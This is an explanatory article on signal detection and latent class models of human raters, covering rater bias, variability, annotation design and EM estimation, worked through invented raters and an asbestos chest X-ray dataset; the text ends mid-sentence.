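# Signal detection models of raters: estimating how biased and how variable human annotators are when the true label is unknown

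## How a rater's answer depends on detection and on where the line is drawn

Signal detection models of raters are statistical models of people who sort or score things, such as teachers marking essays, dentists looking for tooth decay, or annotators deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. A label depends partly on the item and partly on the rater, and two careful raters often label the same item differently. The models describe each rater with a few numbers, mainly how well the rater tells one kind of item from another and how readily the rater gives the higher answer. An analyst can use those numbers to estimate the item's true label.

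An item's *true label* is the category it really belongs to. A laboratory can determine the true label of a blood sample, but there is usually no such test for an essay or a chatbot's answer, which causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

The models build on signal detection theory, an account of how people decide between yes and no on unreliable evidence. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of an observer deciding whether someone is coming up the street on a foggy night. The observer has only a vague outline, a sound like footsteps and a trace of perfume to go on. The theory models the observer as combining these cues into one number, the strength of the evidence. The number tends to be high when someone is there and low when the street is empty, but it varies from night to night even when the facts are the same, so an empty street sometimes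 produces a high number. The observer has to pick a level above which to answer "yes", called the *criterion*.

A content moderator reviewing chatbot answers is in much the same position. Each answer gives the moderator an impression of how harmful it is. That impression is noisy because some harmful answers are more blatant than others and because the same moderator may read the same text differently at different times of day. The moderator says "harmful" when the impression passes the criterion.

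### From radar to raters

Signal detection theory began with engineers. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who receives a varying voltage and must decide whether it came from noise alone or from a signal plus noise, and they derived the best possible receiver for several cases. Tanner and Swets (1954) applied the theory to human vision in *The human use of information*, reporting two experiments in which observers tended towards the behaviour that maximises expected gain. A history in Acoustics Today (2021) places the early work at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group and gives the standard example of a radar operator who must decide whether a blip on a noisy screen is a plane.

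Accounts of the origin of signal detection theory differ a little. According to the Association for Psychological Science's profile *John Swets*, Swets borrowed the idea from radar experts of the Second World War. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* (Anderson, 2015) dates the radar work to the early 1950s, which fits the published papers. David Green and Swets gathered the theory into a 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, which researchers still cite as the classic source.

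Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, needed signal detection theory because their older methods relied on how often people detected a signal that was there. According to Acoustics Today, these methods corrected that figure for false alarms only approximately. Green wrote in a 2020 letter that a sensation is private and "the only objective fact was the observer's response". Ratings have the same problem, because nobody can inspect the impression behind them.

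### Two rates and two numbers

Suppose for the moment that the true labels are known. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of truly positive items to which the rater says yes. The *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of truly negative items to which the rater says yes. Detection, written d′ and read "d-prime", and the criterion, c, follow from these two rates:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

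The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84.

The formulas follow from assuming that a rater's impressions of negative items follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a spread of 1, that impressions of positive items follow an identical curve centred on d′, and that the rater says yes to anything above a cut-off x. The share of negative items above x gives z(F) = −x, and the share of positive items above x gives z(H) = d′ − x. Subtracting the first from the second cancels x and leaves d′, which measures detection alone. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives c = x − d′/2, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves. A rater with a positive c needs more convincing than a neutral rater to say yes, and a rater with a negative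 c needs less. Landy instead measures the criterion from the centre of the negative curve, which adds d′/2 to every value of c.

The running example uses two invented raters, both with d′ = 1.68. Rater A has c = 0 and Rater B has c = 0.8.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, d′ | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 52% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
| Correct answers, half the items positive | 80% | 73% |
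| Correct answers, one item in ten positive | 80% | 91% |

A and B distinguish positives from negatives equally well, but B says yes less often. On a balanced set of 1,000 items, A would say yes about 500 times and B about 283 times, so an item's label depends a good deal on who rates it. Ranking them by accuracy would put A first on a balanced set and B first on a set with few positives, even though neither is better at detection. Kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, does not separate detection ability from readiness to say yes either.

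Real people can also detect about equally well but draw the line in different places. *Signal Detection Models*, an online tutorial, describes a memory experiment in which participants said whether they had seen each of 100 pictures before. Participants 55 and 59 both got 67 right, but participant 55 said "seen" 48 times and participant 59 said it 28 times. Calculated from the published counts, their detection scores are close, at 0.88 and 0.98, while their criteria are 0.03 and 0.63.

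A hundred items give only a rough estimate of d′. For participant 53, the tutorial's estimate is 0.40, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.90, so the data are compatible with anything from no ability to a moderate one. On a short test, a rater may also catch every positive item, which gives a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same two formulas to people who check AI-assisted work for errors, avoids this by adding one half to each count, so that ten hits out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. The correction keeps the estimates finite but adds no information about the rater, and the paper recommends estimating detection across several checking tasks.

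Separating d′ from c is most useful when someone is trying to improve raters. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on a session that taught analysts to spot AI-generated images using 50 generated pictures and only 7 real ones. Such unbalanced examples might simply have taught the analysts to say "AI" more often, which alone could have raised their accuracy. Their d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while c moved by −0.12, a small shift towards answering "AI" that chance could explain (p = 0.230). Most of the gain therefore seems to come from being better able to tell generated images from real ones.

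### The best place for the line

It is tempting to treat any criterion other than zero as a fault. Whether it is one depends on how common positives are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Landy derives the rule for an observer who wants the largest expected gain. Measured from the midpoint, the best criterion is

$$c_{best} = \frac{1}{d'}\left[\ln\frac{P(\text{negative})}{P(\text{positive})} + \ln\frac{\text{value of being right on a negative}}{\text{value of being right on a positive}}\right]$$

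where the value of being right means the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer. When the two kinds of item are equally common and matter equally, both logarithms are zero and Rater A has it right. When both matter equally but only about one item in five is positive, the rule gives 0.8, Rater B's criterion. Let positives fall to one in ten and the best criterion climbs to 1.3. If getting a positive right then matters nine times as much as getting a negative right, the two terms cancel and A's neutral line is best again.

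Radiologists and baggage screeners have reason to draw a strict line because tumours and bombs are rare, and reason to draw a lax one because missing a tumour or bomb is terrible. Landy adds that people are poor at finding the best criterion when positives are very rare or very common. *Measuring the Human Contribution* uses the same rule to define over-reliance on AI, which occurs when a checker's criterion lets through more errors than the stakes justify.

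Raters' criteria can each be reasonable and still cause trouble in an annotation project. If A and B have different criteria and each labels half of a dataset, the labels in the two halves follow different rules.

### Scores on a scale

In many rating jobs, the rater gives a score. A four-point scale needs three criteria, which divide the line of impressions into four intervals, one for each score. Detection, now written d, is the distance between the impressions of two adjacent true categories, again in units of the rater's noise.

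A neutral rater with d = 1.68 places each cut halfway between neighbouring categories. This rater gives an essay that deserves a 3 a score of 3 about 60% of the time, a 4 about 20% of the time, and a 2 (very rarely a 1) otherwise, for an average of 3.0. A stricter rater has the same detection but sets every cut 0.8 higher, as Rater B did. The same essay then gets a 3 only 47% of the time and a 2 almost as often, at 44%, and its average drops to about 2.5. The standard deviation of the scores stays at about 0.65 points.

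*Bias* and *variability* express the same two ideas in score points. *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) defines both relative to an ideal rating, the score that a rater with no bias and perfect reliability would give. Bias, written φ, is the average shift of a rater's scores from the ideal rating, so the strict rater's bias is about −0.5. In this model, bias is negative for severe raters, who tend to score items lower than they deserve, and positive for lenient ones. Variability, written ψ, is the spread of a rater's scores around that rater's own usual score for items of equal quality.

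Suppose fifty essays all deserve a 3 on a scale of 1 to 4. A histogram of a good rater's scores has one tall column over the 3 and short ones on either side. A severe rater's histogram is about as narrow but shifted towards the lower marks. An erratic rater's histogram is low and wide, though it may still be centred on the 3. More variable raters have poorer detection. If a rater's impressions become twice as noisy, d falls by half and the histogram spreads out.

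Patz and colleagues turn this sketch into a table for each rater, with a row for every ideal rating and a column for every score the rater might give. Each row contains the probabilities of those scores. The position of the peak in a row shows the rater's severity, and the spread of the probabilities shows the rater's unreliability.

A single number for bias does not describe every rating habit. Suppose the neutral rater moves only the two outer cuts, each 0.8 further out. An essay that deserves a 4 now gets it 52% of the time instead of 80%, and the same is true of an essay that deserves a 1. This is *centrality*, a tendency to use the middle of the scale and avoid its ends. The rater is severe at the top and lenient at the bottom, so the average bias is zero if the essays are spread evenly over the scale.

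Ordered scores also let an analyst test the model. With yes-or-no answers there are two rates and two parameters, so the model fits any data perfectly, even when a rater's two bell curves have quite different spreads. In that case, d′ would still depend partly on the rater's criterion. Ordered scores have several criteria, each giving its own pair of rates, so the analyst can check whether all the pairs give the same d′.

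### When nobody knows the right answer

So far we have assumed that the true labels are known, so that hits and false alarms can be counted. In an annotation project, they are not. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) analyses the judgements of dentists who differed widely in how many cases they called decayed. Those counts cannot show whether a dentist who found a lot of decay was good at detecting it or had a low criterion. The paper's second dataset is harder to interpret. Dozens of online workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and each saw only some of the thousands of pairs, so a worker who often said yes may just have been given more pairs where it did. In both tasks, where to draw the line is partly a matter of opinion, and the paper notes that the same kind of bias arises when people rate text to align a language model with human values.

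Without true labels, analysts have only the pattern of which raters agreed with each other. They assume the items fall into a small number of unobserved groups, called *latent classes*, and estimate the groups and rater parameters that together best account for that pattern. For yes-or-no labels there are normally two classes. Analysts hope these match the true labels, but the method does not guarantee it. Patz and colleagues, for example, describe their estimated ideal ratings as a kind of consensus among the raters who scored the work, and that consensus can be wrong.

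The calculation usually assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one rater's error gives no clue to another's. The analyst can then multiply the raters' probabilities. Raters A and B both say yes to a positive item with probability 0.80 × 0.52, about 42%, and to a negative item with probability 0.20 × 0.05, about 1%. If half the items are positive, an item with two yeses is positive about 98% of the time.

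The two raters might share a blind spot, such as mistaking any mention of drug doses for harmful advice. If all of B's false alarms fall on items that also fool A, both raters wrongly say yes to 5% of the negative items, and an item they both mark yes is truly positive only about 89 times in 100. An analyst without the true labels sees only the extra agreement and will tend to overestimate both raters' detection. Shared training, instructions and culture can all produce such blind spots, so the assumption that raters' errors are independent given the true label is questionable in most real projects.

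People who run annotation projects want to know which raters are spammers, which need better training, and which only need a clearer statement of where the line is. They also want to know which items are hard, how many are really positive, and what final label each should get. In signal detection terms, a spammer is a rater with no detection (d′ = 0), whose hit rate equals their false alarm rate.

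The number of raters each item needs depends heavily on whether their errors come from noise or bias. If three raters like A vote on every item and err independently, the majority finds 90% of the positives, and with five such raters it finds 94%. With raters like B, a majority of three finds 52% and a majority of five finds 53%. More votes reduce the effect of noise but don't correct a criterion that all the raters share. With only one rating per item, a manager can compare how often each rater says yes but can learn very little else about the raters.

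## Collecting ratings so that rater error can be estimated

When the true labels are unknown, rater error has to be estimated from agreement between raters, so some items need labels from several raters, and the dataset has to record who gave each label. Many datasets lack that record. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice in AI evaluation as three to five ratings per item, with no identifier that follows a rater across items. Dataset makers also often merge the ratings into one label before release, and after that nobody can estimate a rater's errors.

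### Counting answers against unknowns

Suppose Raters A and B from the running example label the same 1,000 items, half of them positive. On average, both say yes to 213 items, only A says yes to 287, only B says yes to 72, and neither says yes to 428. The four counts add up to 1,000, so the data supply three free proportions. The analyst wants five numbers: the share of positive items, and a hit rate and a false alarm rate for each rater. (Detection and criterion carry the same information as the two rates.)

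With three independent counts and five unknowns, very different parameter values can fit equally well. Suppose A never makes a mistake, B has a hit rate of 43% and a false alarm rate of 14%, and half the items are still positive. The expected counts are again 213, 287, 72 and 428, but B's d′ is 0.88 instead of 1.68. Rating more items would not help, because both sets of values give the same expected counts for any number of items.

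Adding a third rater gives eight possible patterns of yes-or-no answers, and therefore seven free proportions for seven unknowns. In general, J raters give 2^J − 1 free proportions for 2J + 1 unknowns.

| Raters per item | Possible answers | Free proportions | Unknowns with two latent classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes or no | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | yes or no | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | yes or no | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | three ordered scores | 8 | 7 |
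| 2 | four ordered scores | 15 | 9 |

The last two rows show why two raters can be enough if they have at least three ordered answers to choose from, a point Lawrence DeCarlo made in the 2002 paper that introduced the latent class signal detection model. The model has few unknowns because it assumes that each rater has one detection parameter and one set of criteria, which apply to both classes. If each rater could have any pattern of errors in each class, two raters with three answers would give nine unknowns, which is again too many to estimate. DeCarlo also warned that a design with few raters needs many items.

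Having enough proportions is necessary but doesn't guarantee that rater error can be estimated. A third rater who guesses adds an equation but no information about the other raters. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) proves this for a simple model in which each rater has one skill parameter. The paper requires at least three raters who do better or worse than guessing, and it requires the raters to be right more often than wrong on average. Without the second requirement, an analyst could swap the labels "positive" and "negative", turn every good rater into a bad one, and fit the data just as well.

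If each item gets only one rating, as with the online workers in the previous section, we can't tell whether a rater's share of yeses comes from the rater or the items. Rater B says yes to 28% of a balanced pile, but a perfect rater would also say yes to 28% of a pile that was 28% positive. Shuffling the items among raters helps a little because every rater then gets a similar mix, so a large gap between two raters' shares of yeses must come from the raters. But it doesn't show which share is wrong, or how noisy either rater is.

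### Who rates what

In the simplest design, called *fully crossed*, every rater rates every item. DICES 350 is a rare example, in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety, giving about 43,000 ratings.

Testing companies usually pay for two ratings per essay. In a *balanced incomplete block* design, each rater scores the same number of essays, and each pair of raters has the same number of essays in common. Cheng (2012), in *The Relation between Uncertainty in Latent Class Membership and Outcomes*, uses ten raters and 1,080 essays. The ten raters form 45 pairs, and each pair shares 24 essays, so each rater scores 216. This design needs 2,160 ratings, while the crossed design, in which every rater scores every essay, needs 10,800.

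Researchers use simulation to measure how much accuracy is lost by collecting fewer ratings. They choose the raters' parameters, generate scores from them, fit the model and check how closely the estimates match the chosen values. Zhou (2019) simulated 100 datasets per condition in *Studies of Extensions of HRM-SDT for Constructed Responses* and found the match excellent for the crossed design and reasonable for the block design. A more flexible model, which lets the distance between adjacent categories vary, gave biased estimates of some parameters in the block design but still detected all the raters' habits.

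DeCarlo studied incomplete designs in two reports for ETS, the US testing organisation. According to Cheng, the data in pilot runs for DeCarlo (2008), *Studies of a Latent-Class Signal-Detection Model for Constructed-Response Scoring*, had so many gaps that the fitting procedure sometimes pushed an estimate to the edge of its range, for instance by estimating that no essays belonged to one class. DeCarlo avoided this by adding the equivalent of a few made-up observations to the table of counts, which pulls the estimates away from the edge.

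Real scoring sessions are seldom balanced, because some raters work faster or stay longer. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example with 1,080 essays in which one rater scores 50 and another scores 400. Park also summarises the results of DeCarlo (2010), *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring*, on unbalanced designs with 10, 20 and 45 pairs of raters. The estimates were good overall, but for raters who scored fewer essays they were more biased and their standard errors were less accurate.

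### How a design falls into separate groups

Two ratings on every item are not always enough to compare all the raters in a dataset. In this invented example, four raters score eight essays from 1 to 4.

| Rater | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 | Essay 6 | Essay 7 | Essay 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | | | | |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | | | | |
| R | | | | | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
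| S | | | | | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Raters P and Q agree well with each other, and so do R and S. But R and S score a full point lower on average, and we can't tell from the grid whether they are harsher or essays 5 to 8 are weaker. The two pairs lack *linkage*, the overlap that puts all the raters on one scale.

If P also scored essay 5 and gave it a 3, that would be weak evidence that P is severe. If both raters are as noisy as the neutral rater of the previous section, whose scores vary by about 0.65 points, the difference between their scores on a single essay varies by about 0.9. They would need to share about 25 essays to bring the uncertainty in their average difference below 0.2. Testing programmes often link raters by having them all score a common set of essays. Wind and Ge (2021) say in *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks* that one or two ratings per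 performance is normal, and that this sparseness makes biased raters harder to find.

*Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2017) models yes-or-no labels by giving each rater a single accuracy, the same for positive and negative items. It represents the raters as a network, linking any two who share items. The paper proves that, even with unlimited shared items, an analyst can work out everyone's accuracy only if the links join all the raters into one network that contains a loop with an odd number of raters. The result also assumes that the raters are better than chance on the whole.

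Agreement rates between raters who share items don't always determine how accurate each rater is. Suppose P shares items with Q, Q with R, R with S, and S with P. Every pair that shares items would agree 74% of the time if P and R were 90% accurate and Q and S 80%, but also if P and R were 98% accurate and Q and S 75%. Having P and R label some of the same items would distinguish the two cases, because they would agree on 82% of those items in the first and 96% in the second.

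Park's unbalanced example is a ring of ten raters, each paired with two neighbours. Ten is even, so the ring would not work for yes-or-no labels under Ma and colleagues' model. It can work for essays because two raters using an ordered scale already provide enough information about both of them.

When labels are yes-or-no and each rater has both a detection and a criterion to estimate, some items need three ratings. Overlap between two raters leaves the share of positive items undetermined, as it did for A and B. Few items have three ratings in sparse data, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the number of items needed as the weak point of methods that rely on triple ratings.

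### Items whose answer is known

Including items whose true label is known, often called gold questions, avoids much of this difficulty. Researchers can count each rater's hits and false alarms on these items directly, and can compare raters who have no ordinary items in common. They can also use gold questions to identify which latent class is the positive one and to test the fitted model.

The number of known items to include depends on the purpose. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) quotes a rule of thumb from research on estimation tasks such as guessing prices. If known items are the only measure of quality, their number should be the square root of the number of labels the worker gives, so a rater with 400 labels would get 20. With ten positive and ten negative items, the estimate of d′ for a rater like A, whose d′ is 1.68, would have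 a standard error of about 0.6, which is precise enough to catch most spammers but not to rank two decent raters.

Items with known labels measure ordinary work only if raters treat them like any other item. Workers can share what they notice, identify the known questions and take more care over them, according to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021). Known questions are easy to spot when a small set keeps repeating. The estimates of raters' detection then come out too high.

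The difficulty of the known items also matters. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) analyzed a crowdsourcing platform and found that good and poor workers differed very little on easy tasks and clearly on harder ones. Project managers tend to pick clear-cut cases as known items because their answers are undisputed, but these cases reveal the least about the raters. When the "known" answer is a vote among several workers, the answer key includes the raters' shared mistakes. A safer option for a finished dataset is to have experts label a random sample of it.

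### When a doubtful answer triggers another rating

Most models assume that the ratings missing from an incomplete design can be ignored. In Cheng's block design they are *missing completely at random*, because the plan fixed which ratings would be missing before anyone read an essay. The models also work under the weaker condition *missing at random*, in which whether a rating is missing can depend only on recorded data.

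Collecting a second rating only where the first looks doubtful saves money, and *How Many Workers to Ask?* argues for collecting fewer ratings on easy tasks. But this can bias estimates of rater error if the file doesn't record the doubt. Suppose Rater A flags items whose impression fell within half a unit of the criterion, only these go to a second rater, and the file records A's yes or no but not the hesitation. Under the running example's assumptions, A flags about 28% of the items and is right on only 60% of them, against 80% overall. Estimating A's d′ from only the items with two ratings would give about 0.5 instead of 1.68.

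Collecting extra ratings for only some items is less harmful when the data that trigger them are recorded. Park describes two large tests, Praxis and TOEFL, in which a third rater steps in when two scores differ by two or more points. The first two scores determine which essays get a third rating, so a model fitted to all the scores can treat the absent third ratings as missing at random. This works only if the testing company keeps the two original scores instead of overwriting them with the third. Agreement calculated from the adjudicated essays alone would still be misleadingly low.

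Recorded triggers can also leave too little information. If a project sends every "harmful" label to a second rater but no "harmless" ones, there are no data on how often the second rater would have disagreed with the "harmless" labels. Rechecking a random sample of all items, in addition to those the trigger selects, solves both problems.

### More items or more raters per item

A project with a fixed budget can collect a few ratings on each of many items, or many ratings on each of a few items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this choice for AI benchmarks that compare two models against human answers. They simulated one model whose answers follow the same distribution as the raters' and another whose answers contain some noise, then looked for the smallest number of human ratings needed to detect the difference reliably. They fitted the simulated raters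 to five real sets of labels. These are the results for three of them, with 30% noise in the noisy model.

| Dataset | Comparing majority answers (accuracy) | Comparing the whole spread of answers (total variation) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive text (D3code) | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

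For accuracy, rating more items usually worked better, except in a set of job-related tweets with twelve categories, where 100 ratings per item worked best. For measures of the whole spread of ratings, more raters per item worked better. But 500 ratings at 80 per item cover only about six conversations. That is enough in a simulation that draws every item from one distribution, but few people would trust a safety benchmark that small.

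The simulation also treats raters as interchangeable, so no simulated person is consistently strict. Pandita and colleagues (2026) instead resampled real raters together with the items they had rated. In the toxicity data, the same people label batches of 20 comments. Keeping those batches intact raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Twenty labels from one strict person share that person's bias, so they contain less information about the comments than twenty labels from different people.

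Estimating rater error requires many ratings from each person. Even if the true labels are known, 20 comments are too few to measure a rater's error well. Benchmark builders who want to correct for individual raters should therefore hire fewer people and give each one more to label, while those who want to compare models should spread the work over many people.

Second ratings also help with scoring. In *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation*, Song, LeBeau and Lee (2021) simulated 144 testing conditions with biased or erratic raters and found that double ratings gave more accurate estimates of students' ability than single ones. The hierarchical rater model, which estimates the raters' habits, was also more accurate than a standard model that ignores them.

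A mixed plan is often the best use of the money. With 2,160 ratings, a project could label 1,560 items once and a random 200 items three times, covering 1,760 items. Patz and colleagues noted in 2002 that digital images of students' work had made it practical to collect six or more ratings for a subset of responses. The analyst can estimate rater error from the items with several ratings and apply those estimates to the rest, provided the subset is random and every rater contributes ratings to it.

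### Checking an existing dataset

These checks need only the raw file and someone who remembers how the project ran.

1. Look for a rater identifier that stays the same across items. If there is none, stop: rater error can't be estimated from this file.
2. Count the ratings per item. Yes-or-no labels need some items with three or more independent ratings, and ordered scores need some with at least two.
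3. Count the items per rater. For yes-or-no labels, 100 items give only a rough estimate of detection even when the answers are known, so treat raters with fewer as a group.
4. Draw the raters as points and join those who share items. Then erase every line that rests on fewer than about 20 items and see whether the drawing is still in one piece. If it isn't, compare raters only within each piece.
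5. Find out how items reached raters. If raters chose their own, or specialists got the hard ones, differences between averages mix the rater with the items.
6. Ask why some items have extra ratings. Random selection is fine, and a recorded rule is usually workable. If somebody's unrecorded doubt decided it, don't estimate rater error from those items alone.
7. Check that the file holds each rater's first answer, given before any discussion or adjudication.
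8. If there are known items, check who set the answers, how many different ones each rater saw, and whether they were as hard as the rest.

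## Estimating raters' errors on yes-or-no labels when the truth is unknown

Three experienced readers each examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men employed in asbestos mines and mills, and noted whether the lining of the lungs looked thickened. All three said no for 1,513 men and yes for 34, and disagreed about the other 145. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives the counts for every pattern of answers. The readers' answers could not be checked against a definitive diagnosis, because there was none.

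DeCarlo used these films to illustrate the latent class signal detection model. Three readers are just enough to fit it, because their labels give seven free proportions and the model has seven unknowns.

### The latent class signal detection model

The model gives every film an unknown class, x = 0 for negative or x = 1 for positive. For rater j, the probability of giving an answer no higher than k to an item in class x is

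$$P(Y_j \le k \mid x) = F(c_{jk} - d_j\,x)$$

Here F(t) is the share of a bell-shaped curve that lies below the point t. A positive film shifts the reader's impressions up by d, so the reader is less likely to stay below the criterion. With yes-or-no answers there is only one criterion per rater. If we code no as 0 and yes as 1, the rater says no to a negative item with probability F(c) and to a positive item with probability F(c − d). The hit rate h and the false alarm rate f (in small letters, since F now stands for the curve) are therefore

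$$h_j = 1 - F(c_j - d_j), \qquad f_j = 1 - F(c_j)$$

The criterion is now measured from the centre of the negative curve, as Landy does, so a neutral rater has c = d/2 instead of the 0 given by the formulas for known labels. The X-ray estimates also replace the normal curve with the logistic curve, F(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), which has a similar shape but a standard deviation of about 1.8 instead of 1, so d comes out nearly twice as large as d′.

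The last unknown is the class size p, the share of items that are positive. An item can get a given set of answers by being positive or by being negative, so the model adds the two probabilities. Within each class it multiplies over the raters, which is where conditional independence comes in:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_J) = p\prod_j h_j^{\,y_j}(1-h_j)^{1-y_j} + (1-p)\prod_j f_j^{\,y_j}(1-f_j)^{1-y_j}$$

Each y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the exponents select h or 1 − h, and f or 1 − f. Multiplying this expression over all the items gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole dataset under a given set of parameters. The analyst looks for the parameters that maximize the likelihood.

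### Fitting the model step by step

The *expectation-maximization algorithm*, or EM, estimates both the true labels and each reader's hit and false alarm rates. It starts with a guess at one, then alternates between estimating the rates from the labels and using the rates to work out how likely each film is to be positive. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, applied it to errors in patient records and called it "slow but sure".

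1. Give each item a starting probability μ of being positive, for instance 1 if most raters said yes and 0 otherwise.
2. Estimate the parameters by counting, with each item counted as μ of a positive and 1 − μ of a negative. The class size p is the average of μ. A rater's hit rate is the sum of μ over the items that the rater marked yes, divided by the sum of μ over all the items the rater saw. The false alarm rate is the same fraction with 1 − μ in place of μ. (This is the maximization step.)
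3. Use these rates to recalculate μ for every item with Bayes' theorem. (This is the expectation step.)
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.
5. Convert the rates into detection and criterion. With the logistic curve, c = −logit(f) and d = logit(h) − logit(f), where logit(q) = ln[q/(1 − q)] is the log-odds of a probability.

In the X-ray data, 76 films got a yes from at least two readers. Treating those 76 as the positives gives starting hit rates of 86%, 75% and 84% for Readers 1, 2 and 3. With these rates, a film to which only Reader 3 said yes has a 10% chance of being positive. The 21 such films therefore count as about two positives that Readers 1 and 2 missed. After one round, the estimated number of positives rises to 80, and the hit rates fall to 83%, 70% and 81%. Further rounds move the numbers in the same direction by smaller and smaller amounts until they settle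 at 92 positives and hit rates of 77%, 64% and 75%.

No round of the algorithm can lower the likelihood, but it may stop at a local peak that is not the highest, as Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) note in their review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*. The usual precaution is to run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood.

Two solutions share the highest likelihood, because swapping the names of the classes doesn't change how well the model fits the data. If we start the algorithm with the probabilities reversed, so that the 1,513 films with three noes count as positive, it settles on a solution in which 94.6% of the films are "positive" and Reader 3 has a hit rate of 1%, a false alarm rate of 75% and a d of −5.69. This is the first solution with the class names swapped.

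A negative d for nearly every rater usually means the names of the two classes are swapped, and the analyst can swap them back. Starting from the majority answer normally avoids the problem. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* rules it out by requiring each rater's hit rate to exceed the false alarm rate, but warns against this constraint when some raters really do answer backwards. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) reports online workers who inverted their labels because they had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction.

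### What the X-ray readers' numbers mean

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, d | 5.69 | 3.89 | 5.69 |
| Criterion, c | 4.51 | 3.30 | 4.60 |
| Hit rate | 77% | 64% | 75% |
| False alarm rate | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Hit rate if the majority answer were the truth | 86% | 75% | 84% |

The estimated share of positive films is 5.4%.

Reader 3's d of 5.69 is equivalent to a d′ of about 3.0, far higher than the 1.68 of the invented Rater A. Yet Reader 3 misses a quarter of the positive films, while Rater A misses a fifth of the positive items, because Reader 3's criterion is 4.60, well above the neutral value of 2.85. With the neutral criterion, Reader 3 would find about 87 of the 92 positives instead of 69, but would also raise about 88 false alarms instead of 16.

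Whether that line is too strict depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. If the two were equally bad, the best criterion would be even stricter than Reader 3's, because positive films are so rare. Reader 3's line is about right if a missed case is one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Most patients would probably put the ratio higher, which would make the line too strict for them.

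The hit rates are much less certain than the false alarm rates because they rest on about 92 positive films, and nobody knows exactly which films those are. Walter and Irwig's standard errors for the hit rates are 11, 17 and 12 percentage points, so the data cannot show that Reader 2 misses more cases than the others. The standard errors for the false alarm rates are half a percentage point or less, and Reader 2's false alarm rate is clearly higher than the others'. Walter and Irwig note that Reader 2 may be less accurate or may use a different diagnostic strategy, and that the results would also look like this if Readers 1 and 3 tended to make the same mistakes.

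Scoring each reader against the majority answer is easier, but it makes all three readers look more accurate than they are, as the last row of the table shows. Each reader's own answer counts toward the majority they are scored against. The majority method also counts about 18 positive films as negative because they got fewer than two yeses, so the readers who missed them are not marked wrong. The method estimates that 4.5% of films are positive.

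### From answers to a label

Readers 2 and 3 said yes to 11 films to which Reader 1 said no. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that such a film is positive. We multiply the share of positives by the probability that a positive film gets these answers, then do the same for negatives:

$$\text{positive: } 0.0545 \times 0.644 \times 0.749 \times 0.235 \approx 0.0062$$

$$\text{negative: } 0.9455 \times 0.0354 \times 0.0100 \times 0.989 \approx 0.0003$$

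The positive route accounts for about 95% of the total. So a film with this pattern is very probably positive, even though one of the two best readers said no. The same calculation for all eight patterns gives:

| Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Films | Chance that the film is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 34 | over 99.9% |
| yes | no | yes | 19 | 99% |
| yes | yes | no | 12 | 95% |
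| no | yes | yes | 11 | 95% |
| no | no | yes | 21 | 28% |
| yes | no | no | 23 | 27% |
| no | yes | no | 59 | 6% |
| no | no | no | 1,513 | 0.1% |

If we call a film positive when its estimated chance of being positive is above 50%, we get the same labels as a majority vote. The model adds information about the films with a single yes. A lone yes from Reader 1 or Reader 3 is wrong about three times in four, but a clinic that worries about missed cases would still want to recheck those 44 films. A lone yes from Reader 2 is much weaker evidence.

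### How much each vote weighs

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum and shows how much each vote counts. The log-odds that an item is positive, given all the answers, are

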